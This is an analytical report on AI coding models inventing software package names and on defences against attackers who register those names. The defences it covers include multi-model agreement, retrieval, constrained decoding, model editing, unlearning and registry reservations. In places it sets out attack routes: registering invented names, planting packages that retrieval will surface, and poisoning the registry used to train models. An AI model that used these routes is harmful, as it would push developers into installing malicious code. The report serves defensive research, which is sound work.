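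Some randomness can therefore improve accuracy, especially if the model can try several times and there is a way to recognise a right answer. If each try has a 20 percent chance of success, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed 89 percent of the time. Orly and colleagues checked answers to programming questions by running tests on the code. This is risky when the code needs an unfamiliar package, because installing the package to run the tests may run an attacker's code.

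Random answers are also harder to reproduce. Two developers on the same team may ask the same question and receive different packages, and the team then has to maintain both. If one of the packages is hostile, asking the AI model again may not show where it came from. A project can record the exact packages it installed so that later installations match, but the first choice is still random.

Defenders also benefit from predictable errors. Unit 42 could watch for registrations of particular domains only because its models kept giving the same names. In the example of a million requests, a registry that reserved the most common invented name would keep 20,000 of the 40,000 errors from reaching an attacker. After randomisation, reserving one name would stop only 500 of 50,000.

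Rare names also take many queries to find. If an AI model gives a certain invented name once in 1,000 answers to a question, a defender has to ask that question about 3,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An attacker is no more likely to see a given name, but can exploit any that turn up, while the defender has to find the ones the attacker chose.

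## Relying on several different models

Using several AI models can protect people in two ways. If developers use different models, a package name that only one model invents reaches only that model's users. A developer can also ask several models the same question and accept only the packages they agree on, which catches errors that only one model makes. Both defences depend on models making different mistakes. If several models invent the same name, it reaches the users of all of them and looks more trustworthy to a developer who compares their answers.

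### How many invented names do models share?

In the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81 percent of the different invented names were each given by only one of the 16 models. Churilov compared the five models of 2026 in pairs, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of invented names two models share divided by the number that either of them gave. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of 1,005 names, a similarity of 34 percent, which was well above any other pair. The average was 22 percent, and the lowest was 17 percent, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

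The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5 percent of the distinct invented names but 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. Most invented names therefore come from only one or a few models, but a developer who encounters an invented name has a good chance of seeing one that all five models produce.

In Churilov's data, the shared names have 26 mentions each on average, and the others have 1.7. This difference does not mean that a name becomes common because models share it, since a name that every model gives often is also more likely to turn up in all five samples. Suppose all five models are equally likely to give a certain name. If each gives it five times per 40,000 answers on average, it will appear in all five samples about 97 percent of the time. If each gives it only once on average, it will appear in all five about 10 percent of the time.

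Rare names also make the models look more different than they are. If a model gave 1,000 invented names at random, each once per run on average, two runs of that model would share only about 46 percent of their combined names. Churilov asked each model each question once, so there is no measured overlap between runs of the same model to compare with the 22 percent.

Repository addresses show a similar pattern. Spira and colleagues collected 1,616 different addresses from six models. Of the addresses that an outsider could have registered, only 18 came from more than one model. But for two of the ten recent projects, all six models gave the same registrable address, which made up about a third of their answers.

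### Different models for different users

In the earlier example of a million requests, a single model made 40,000 errors, and half of them were the same invented name. Suppose the users divide evenly among five models with the same error rate, and half of each model's errors are one invented name that differs from model to model. An attacker using one of these names reaches 4,000 people instead of 20,000. If all five models produce the same name, the attacker still reaches 20,000.

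Even when each model most often invents a different name, an attacker can reach the same 20,000 people by registering five names. In Churilov's figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 605 different names, and all five models together invented 2,282. These figures suggest that an attacker who wanted every name would have to register fewer than four times as many if users were spread over all five models instead of all using Claude Haiku 4.5, and registering packages is free.

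Some users would also end up with a worse model. Of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest error rate per mention, 3.63 percent, compared with an average of 4.46 percent. If everyone used Haiku and then spread out evenly across the five, mentions of invented packages would rise by about 23 percent, assuming the models mention equally many packages. That increase would benefit an attacker who held all the invented names.

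Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Writers on the subject often compare it to a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even without such a disaster.

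In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy an algorithmic ranking from a vendor that sells both firms the same one. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

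To see how this can happen, suppose one of three candidates is strong and the other two are equally weak. A firm's own ranking puts the strong candidate first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. When either ranking fails to do so, the strong candidate is equally likely to be second or third. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate.

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
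|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms buy it and end up with 42.5 percent each instead of 44. If the first firm overlooks the strong candidate, the second may still notice that candidate when it ranks separately, but it repeats the mistake when they share a ranking.

The harm may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

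Developers don't compete for packages as firms compete for candidates, so this mechanism doesn't apply to them directly. But an attacker can create a similar conflict between individual and common interests. Suppose model A invents a domain in 4 percent of answers and model B in 5 percent, and half of each model's errors point to a single domain, which differs between the models. If all million requests go to model A, its most common invented domain receives 20,000 visitors. If half go to each model, the two domains receive 10,000 and 12,500. An attacker who needs 15,000 visitors to recover the price of a domain would register one in the first case and none in the second. But each user would still choose model A for its lower error rate, and if they all did, the attack would be profitable again.

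### Why different companies' models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards that rank AI models by their scores on multiple-choice questions.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 349 | 71 |
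| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike.

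The comparison with random answers makes the agreement look more surprising than it is, because some wrong options are usually chosen more often than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one of them attracts three quarters of all mistakes while the other two split the rest evenly. Two models that err independently would then pick the same wrong option 59 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the Helm figure. Models can agree without copying one another if they are prone to the same mistakes, just as separate teams of programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made errors on some of the same inputs.

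AI models are very unlikely to invent the same package name by chance, because the number of possible names is practically unlimited. If five models produce the same name, something other than chance must have led them to it.

Shared training text is the most likely explanation for different models inventing the same package names, since it exposes every company's model to the same informal names. But two models could also invent the same name by extending the same naming convention too far, even if they learned the convention from different pages. Churilov could not tell which of these explains the large overlap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

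If an error comes from public training text, one company can correct its own model, but its competitors' models will keep making the error. A model can also learn errors from text that another model wrote.

AI models also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers compared the answers by turning them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Different models' answers were, on average, between 71 and 82 percent similar. The 50 most similar answers to a request typically came from about eight models. The researchers mention shared data and training on AI-written text as possible causes, but did not test them.

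Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the resemblance. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32 percent of those pairs also had similarity scores above 80 percent. The original study's pairs exceeded that score two to three times as often, so some resemblance remains. In a new test with 15 models from three companies, about 80 percent of the metaphors compared time to a river. People might do the same, but neither study measured how varied human answers are.

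Because of this resemblance, different models will often recommend the same popular software package. This is harmless when the package is good, but a developer who switches models for a fresh opinion may get the same recommendation in different words.

### Accepting only what the models agree on

A package name that many models recommend is much more likely to be real than one that only a single model recommends. In the 2024 study, the number of invented names fell steeply as the number of models that gave them rose, while real names were spread much more evenly across the same range.

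Suppose a coding tool receives 10,000 recommended names from one model, 400 of them invented. The tool sends the same questions to a second model and keeps only the names that both models produce. The second model repeats 80 percent of the real names and 10 percent of the invented ones. The tool then keeps 7,680 real names and 40 invented ones, so the share of invented names falls from 4 percent to about 0.5 percent.

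However, an attacker who holds the names behind the remaining 40 errors loses nothing, and may even gain. If half of the developers used to inspect unfamiliar packages before installing them, and would have spotted the attack, only 20 of the 40 recommendations would have succeeded. All 40 will succeed if agreement between two models persuades every developer to skip the inspection. Comparing the models' answers still helps overall because it stops the other 360 errors, but developers should still inspect the package.

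Nobody has measured how many invented package names would pass a check like this, but Churilov's figures give an upper limit for a stricter version. If a tool had accepted only names that all five models gave, at most 42 percent of the invented mentions could have passed. The true figure is probably much lower, since the models would have to give the same name in answer to the same question, and the 104 names could have come up in answers to different questions.

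Research on other tasks shows how quickly the benefit of adding models runs out. *Nine judges* sounds like a large panel, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that the nine models it tested on a labelling task were worth about two independent ones. The estimate comes from the formula

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

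Asking different models is still much better than asking one model repeatedly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) compared the two approaches on tasks such as checking facts and mathematical solutions. It estimated how strongly the underlying tendencies to err were correlated, a different measure from the one above. The median correlation was about 0.6 for open models from different families but 1.00 for repeated answers from one model, so a majority vote among three repeated answers brought almost no improvement.

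Errors that one model repeats confidently can also appear in other companies' models. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a difficult science question at least 80 percent of the time, that answer was wrong in 48 percent of cases. In a smaller comparison, some of the confident errors also appeared in Claude models more often than chance would explain.

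*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between independently trained models can pick out correct solutions better than specialised AI models trained to check reasoning step by step. It attributes this to the models making different errors. Going by the 2024 figure of 81 percent, models do differ in most of the package names they invent, but not in the ones that would be most useful to an attacker.

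A developer could also ask a second model whether a package exists. Spracklen and colleagues tried this with a mixture of real and invented Python package names. On both accuracy measures, GPT-4 Turbo scored 91 percent for names from other models and 89 percent for names from its own answers, while GPT-3.5 scored 78 and 82 percent. So a different model was not consistently a better judge than the one that had produced the name. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it often marked a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer itself.

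### Computation, disagreement and weaker models

Asking several models costs more than asking one. Based on Churilov's estimates, one answer from each of the five models cost about 3 cents in total, compared with about 0.03 cents for DeepSeek alone. The difference hardly matters for a person who asks a few questions a day, but it would matter for an agent that makes thousands of calls. The agent would also have to wait for the slowest model.

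The models will often disagree when nothing is wrong. If two packages suit a task equally well and each of two models picks one at random, the models disagree half the time. Some models also decline many requests. GPT-5.4-mini did so in Churilov's test, so a tool that required GPT-5.4-mini's agreement would have rejected many good recommendations from the other models. A person or another program has to settle these cases, and the check achieves little if a tired developer picks the name that sounds best.

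The harm weaker models do depends on how the tool counts their answers. In a majority vote, they can outvote a better model. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often didn't select it, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

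If the tool accepts only unanimous answers, a weak model cannot get an invented name accepted when the others did not give it, but it can block a correct one. If two models each name the one right package 90 percent of the time, independently of each other, they both name it 81 percent of the time. Adding a third independent model that is right 60 percent of the time reduces this to about 49 percent.

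A tool could instead try to choose the best model for each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested four ways of doing this with 15 models, and none did noticeably better than always using the single best model. In a larger test with 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, so no method of choosing among their answers could have gotten those problems right. The models may have given different wrong answers, though, so a tool that checked for agreement might still have detected a problem.

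Choosing models for independent errors can conflict with choosing them for accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was only 0.07. But the open models were less accurate on that test, and the panels with the most independent errors did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

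## Removing or blocking the error instead

Randomising answers and mixing models leave most errors in place and mainly change who encounters them. Other defences make the errors rarer or stop them before anyone installs anything. In the million-request example, the AI model made 40,000 errors, and randomising turned these into 50,000 spread evenly over 100 names. Suppose extra training had instead removed 88 percent of the original errors, as one method described below did in its own tests. An attacker who held every remaining name would reach 4,800 people, whereas an attacker exploiting the randomised model would reach 5,000 with only ten names.

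### Looking names up before answering

In retrieval, software searches a catalogue before the AI model answers and adds what it finds to the prompt. Djire and colleagues searched each language's registry for five packages related to the task and gave the results to their eight small models. On average, the share of package mentions that were invented fell from 29.7 to 18.1 percent, the largest drop among the seven defences they compared. The share fell in some languages but rose in others.

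| Language | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |

With retrieval, every model improved in Python and Ruby, and all but one improved in Rust. In JavaScript, seven of the eight got worse, and the average error rate rose by 12.7 percentage points. The smallest Gemma model's rate rose from 33.7 to 60.9 percent. Djire and colleagues suspect their npm index or search settings but did not identify the cause. Liu and colleagues, who found that retrieval slightly raised one model's error rate in Python, suggest that the extra information may make a model overconfident. A team that adds retrieval should measure the error rate again in each language it uses.

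Retrieval can also help when the user's prompt contains a fabricated name. In Python, it cut the larger Gemma model's error rate on such prompts from 77.2 to 11.4 percent. But it raised the Llama model's rate in Rust from 49.1 to 71.4 percent. Retrieval doesn't guarantee that the error is avoided, because the model's output may not follow the search results.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, the search made answers take between 10 and 70 percent longer. It also gives attackers a new target, because a hostile package with a well-chosen description could appear in the results. The model would then recommend an existing package that seems to fit the task, so the attack wouldn't need an invented name.

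### Allowing only listed names

Restricted generation goes further by preventing the AI model from writing any name that is not on a list. Liu and colleagues' tool, PackMonitor, monitors the model's output and applies this restriction after the words "pip install".

Suppose the list contained only openpyxl, openai and pandas. Once the model has written "open", PackMonitor sets the score to minus infinity for every token that doesn't continue towards openpyxl or openai. In the temperature formula, exp(−∞) is 0, so the decoder cannot pick those tokens at any temperature. The name can end only when it matches a complete entry on the list.

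Using a list of 706,618 PyPI names, PackMonitor eliminated invented package names from install commands for all five models tested. Without it, 3.3 to 8.4 percent of the models' package mentions were invented. With PackMonitor, answers took 7 to 28 percent longer, adding 0.06 to 0.58 seconds. Preparing the list takes more than four seconds, but the software does this once and reuses the result.

The zero result applies only to the commands PackMonitor monitors. Projects often list their packages in a separate file, and Liu and colleagues did not test such files or full coding agents. Only the model's operator can change its token scores, so customers of a hosted model have to wait for the provider to offer this kind of monitoring.

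A listed name can also be wrong for the task, because a model that was about to invent a name must now choose a real one, which may belong to a package that does something else. Scores on a standard coding test did not change, but PackMonitor does not interfere with ordinary code, so that test could hardly have revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues did not measure how well the replacement packages suited the task.

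The list also has to be kept up to date. By Churilov's count, PyPI had about 857,000 names in July 2026. A tool still using PackMonitor's list then would have blocked roughly 150,000 packages, most of them presumably legitimate.

### Changing the AI model

A provider can also train the model to make fewer of these errors. The simplest method, fine-tuning, continues the model's training on examples that contain only real packages. In the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, this cut the error rate of one DeepSeek model from 16.1 to 2.7 percent. But the share of problems the model solved on a standard coding test fell from 72.6 to 45.7 percent, a drop few developers would accept.

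Model editing tries to avoid this damage by changing only a small part of the model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a method called BOUND in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. It first measures which parts of the model most affect its preference for invented names over real ones. It then attaches small sets of extra numbers to the top five parts and trains only those numbers. The training aims to make real names more likely and invented names less likely, while keeping the model's other behaviour close to what it was.

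The researchers tested BOUND on three open models, using prompts for which a model had invented a name in at least three of five attempts. Each edit used 50 of these prompts. Invented names fell from 44.6 to 9.0 percent of mentions on those 50 prompts, and from 44.2 to 15.3 percent on prompts not used in the edit. When the edited models wrote install commands, the rate fell from 33.4 to 22.0 percent. When they wrote whole programs, it fell only from 26.2 to 22.8 percent. The edit therefore worked best on prompts like those used to make it, which asked for lists of packages, but developers more often ask for code.

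An edit takes less than two minutes on a powerful computer, and the result fits in under a megabyte. Scores on the coding test changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Error rates alone can make an edit look better than it is. ROME, an older editing method, reduced the share of a Llama model's answers that contained an invented package name from 83 to 16 percent. But the edited model had mostly stopped naming packages, and only about 1 percent of its answers contained a real one.

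Unlearning trains a model to stop producing certain outputs. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) applies it in a loop that needs no human labels. The model answers prompts, and software looks up each package name in the registry. Training then makes the tokens of real names more likely and those of missing names less likely, while keeping the rest of the answer close to what the model wrote before. The software then rewrites the prompts to bring out more errors, and the loop repeats. This reduced the rate of invented names by 88 percent on new variations of the prompts, and the model kept its scores on standard coding tests.

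Attackers can respond to both methods by querying the changed model and collecting the errors that remain. Neither study reports whether those errors are concentrated on a few names or spread over many, so exposure for an attacker with one or two names could fall by more or less than the error rate. Providers would also have to repeat the work for each new model.

### When the invented name exists

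Checking that a package exists just before installing it saves time but prevents no attacks, because the install command already checks the registry. Many security guides still recommend this check, which is the simplest defence. Suppose an AI model invents a package name in 400 of 10,000 answers, and attackers have registered the names in 4 of those 400. The check stops the other 396, which would have failed to install anyway, and lets through the 4 malicious packages.

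Checking names is more useful earlier, while a tool is writing code or documentation, because it can keep an unclaimed name out of files where other people would find it later. The name react-codeshift spread through 237 repositories before Eriksen registered it, and a check at the start would have prevented that.

Retrieval, restricted generation and unlearning share this weakness if they rely on the current registry. Once an attacker's package is on PyPI, a search can return it and an updated version of PackMonitor's list will include it. The effect on unlearning is worse, because training that reinforces names found in the registry would teach the model to recommend the attacker's package more often. Churilov reports that Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning", where the oracle is the registry. It would rarely have happened so far, because people have registered only about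 1 percent of the invented names.

BOUND uses older registry data and treats a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training cutoff, so a name that an attacker registers afterwards still counts as invented. But so does every legitimate package first published after the cutoff. An old list can also contain malicious packages that the registry has since removed, so a tool should accept only names on both the old and current lists.

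Names that are already registered may be a large part of the problem. In August 2026, Raj and Sahu reported that their coding agent had flagged 179 package recommendations as suspicious. In half of these cases, the package was already on PyPI. They describe such packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they did not inspect them individually.

Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four of them: pil, faiss, tabula and haystack. All four exist but look abandoned. The tabula package, which formats text tables, was last released in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py. The haystack package, which searches a computer's memory, last changed in 2017. The well-known toolkit for AI applications is haystack-ai. The last release of faiss came out in 2019. Nobody published these three to exploit AI coding tools, which hardly existed then. A developer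 who installs one gets the wrong package but probably comes to no other harm, unless somebody takes over the abandoned project.

Many of the 90 flags on registered packages may not have been errors. Raj and Sahu's agent collects names from import statements as well as install commands, and a package's import name can differ from the name used to install it. For example, the correct import for tabula-py is "import tabula". The other three names are also correct import names, as are two more on the list, camelot and skimage. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags, and pil alone for 36. The agent has a table for translating import names into package names, but uses it only when PyPI has no package under the import name. So "half" is a poor estimate of how often AI models recommend a package that a squatter holds.

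Existence checks can also flag legitimate package names. Schipper went through the 34 package names that AI agents had tried to install on one computer in a month. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a tool Schipper had written but never published.

### Age, use and publisher

A checker needs evidence beyond the name to tell an attacker's package from an established one, but most of the available evidence is easy to fake or counts against honest newcomers.

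| Cue | How an attacker can imitate it | Honest packages it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| The package is old | Registering early and waiting, or taking over an abandoned project | New projects |
| It has many releases | Publishing trivial updates | Small tools that need no changes |
| Many people download it | Automated downloads | New or specialised packages |
| It links to public source code | Linking to somebody else's project | Projects that keep their code elsewhere |
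| Its publisher has a good record | Taking over a trusted account | First-time authors |

Slopsquatting creates a further problem for download counts, because AI errors themselves produce downloads. Lanyado's empty huggingface-cli package was downloaded thousands of times within three months, so a checker that accepted packages based on their popularity would eventually have accepted it.

Two cues, the number of maintainers and the presence of a link to GitHub, carried 82 percent of the weight in Raj and Sahu's checker. A simple rule that used only these two did as well as the full statistical model. Both cues are weak, because honest packages often appear to have no maintainers (PyPI does not normally show outsiders who maintains a package) and anyone can add a link. Raj and Sahu did not test packages that an attacker had dressed up to look genuine. They also warn that the checker would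 treat a new honest package as suspicious for months.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* handles weak cues by attaching a probability to each warning. A name missing from PyPI gets about 98 percent. A package less than 180 days old gets 40 percent if it has only one release, 30 percent if it names no author, and 25 percent if its description is empty or a single word. The researchers set the last three figures by judgement and plan to correct them as results come in.

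In a test with 1,734 programs written by six AI models, the three weaker cues added ten warnings, all about the same two young packages. The researchers stress that both packages may be legitimate. All ten warnings came from prompts that asked for obscure libraries by name, and none came from the 1,134 programs for ordinary tasks. The test cannot show how well the cues would catch a real attacker.

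A probability lets each user set a separate threshold for each action. The researchers suggest that a company might send anything above 20 percent to a person for review and block automatically only above 90 percent. Someone who publishes a new package then has to wait for a reviewer but is not blocked.

Age is probably the most useful of these cues. The attacker behind the August 2026 campaign published hundreds of packages in about 48 hours. A company that refused packages less than a month old would have been safe from all of them for their first month, while registries and security companies had time to find and remove them. A waiting rule also delays the attacker's income, but it does little against someone who registers a name, leaves it harmless for a year and then adds malicious code.

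### Reserved names and watch lists

A registry can block the name itself. PyPI keeps a list of names that nobody may register, and npm sometimes puts its own empty package under a name that an attacker has used. Either measure protects the users of every AI model, including old models that no provider will correct.

Reserving a fairly short list of names could cover a large share of the errors, since the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's survey invented made up 42 percent of the mentions of invented names. Existing registry rules already block many of the 104, so reserving the rest would add less than 42 percent. The list would also need regular updates, because new models make new errors. Repeating Churilov's survey every month at $1,160 each time would cost a registry about $14,000 a year, plus the staff time to deal with authors who want one of the names for an honest project.

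How a registry reserves a name affects the other defences. A name on PyPI's prohibited list has no package, so an existence check rejects it. An empty placeholder passes that check, and unlearning that relied on the registry to tell real names from invented ones would reinforce the name unless somebody marked it as a placeholder.

A watch list leaves the names open but triggers an alert when someone registers one. A person can then inspect the package, and honest authors can keep the names they choose. Unit 42 did this with web domains, where nobody can reserve every plausible address. Watching fails if the package looks harmless when it first appears. Attackers could also steal the list and use it to choose which names to register. They could use a registry's records of failed requests the same way, since these show which missing packages people tried to install.

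Both measures depend on knowing the names in advance, so randomising an AI model's answers undermines them. In the example of a million requests, an attacker takes the ten most common names that are still free. The table shows how many people the attacker reaches.

| | No names reserved | Ten most common names reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable errors | 21,818 | 2,020 |
| Randomised errors | 5,000 | 5,000 |

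Randomising helps a great deal if nobody reserves any names, but it makes matters worse if the registry first reserves the ten most common ones, because the attacker then reaches 5,000 people instead of 2,020. Reserving names does not help after randomising, since the next ten are just as common.

The registry has to reserve a name before an attacker registers it. So far it would usually have had time, since people have registered few invented names. Reserving names in bulk is harder for domains, which cost money and which no single registry controls, and randomising is more useful there.

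Randomising could also make model editing and unlearning harder, because developers must observe an error before they can train it away. BOUND's training prompts, for example, had produced invented names in most attempts.

### Combining defences and paying for them

Restricted generation blocks every unlisted name, whether or not anyone predicted it, so it is compatible with randomising. With a list of vetted packages, a provider could let the AI model vary its recommendations without adding invented names. Restriction also works well with retrieval, because the search finds packages that suit the task and the restriction keeps the model to the list. Training can reduce errors that the restriction does not cover, such as those in ordinary code.

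These measures protect the user from an attacker's package only if the attacker cannot get it onto the list. That requires an older list, a waiting period or a human reviewer. Reserved names help people who have none of these.

| Defence | Who has to act | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | AI provider or maker of the coding tool | Keeping a search index, slower answers |
| Restricted generation | Whoever runs the AI model | Keeping the list current, refusing new packages |
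| Editing or unlearning | AI provider | Training and testing each new model |
| Reputation checks | Maker of the coding tool | Developers' time for false alarms, fewer users for new packages |
| Reserved names | Registry | Repeated surveys, disputes with honest authors |
| Watch lists | Registry or security company | Repeated surveys, inspecting new packages |

If one AI provider pays for a survey of invented names and gives the results to a registry, the reserved names also protect its competitors' customers, so each provider may prefer to leave the work to another. Providers could share the cost, or send registries the missing names that their own tools come across, which would cost very little.

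A company that runs its own agents can do the most on its own by letting them install only packages its staff have approved. The staff then have to review every request for a new package while developers wait.
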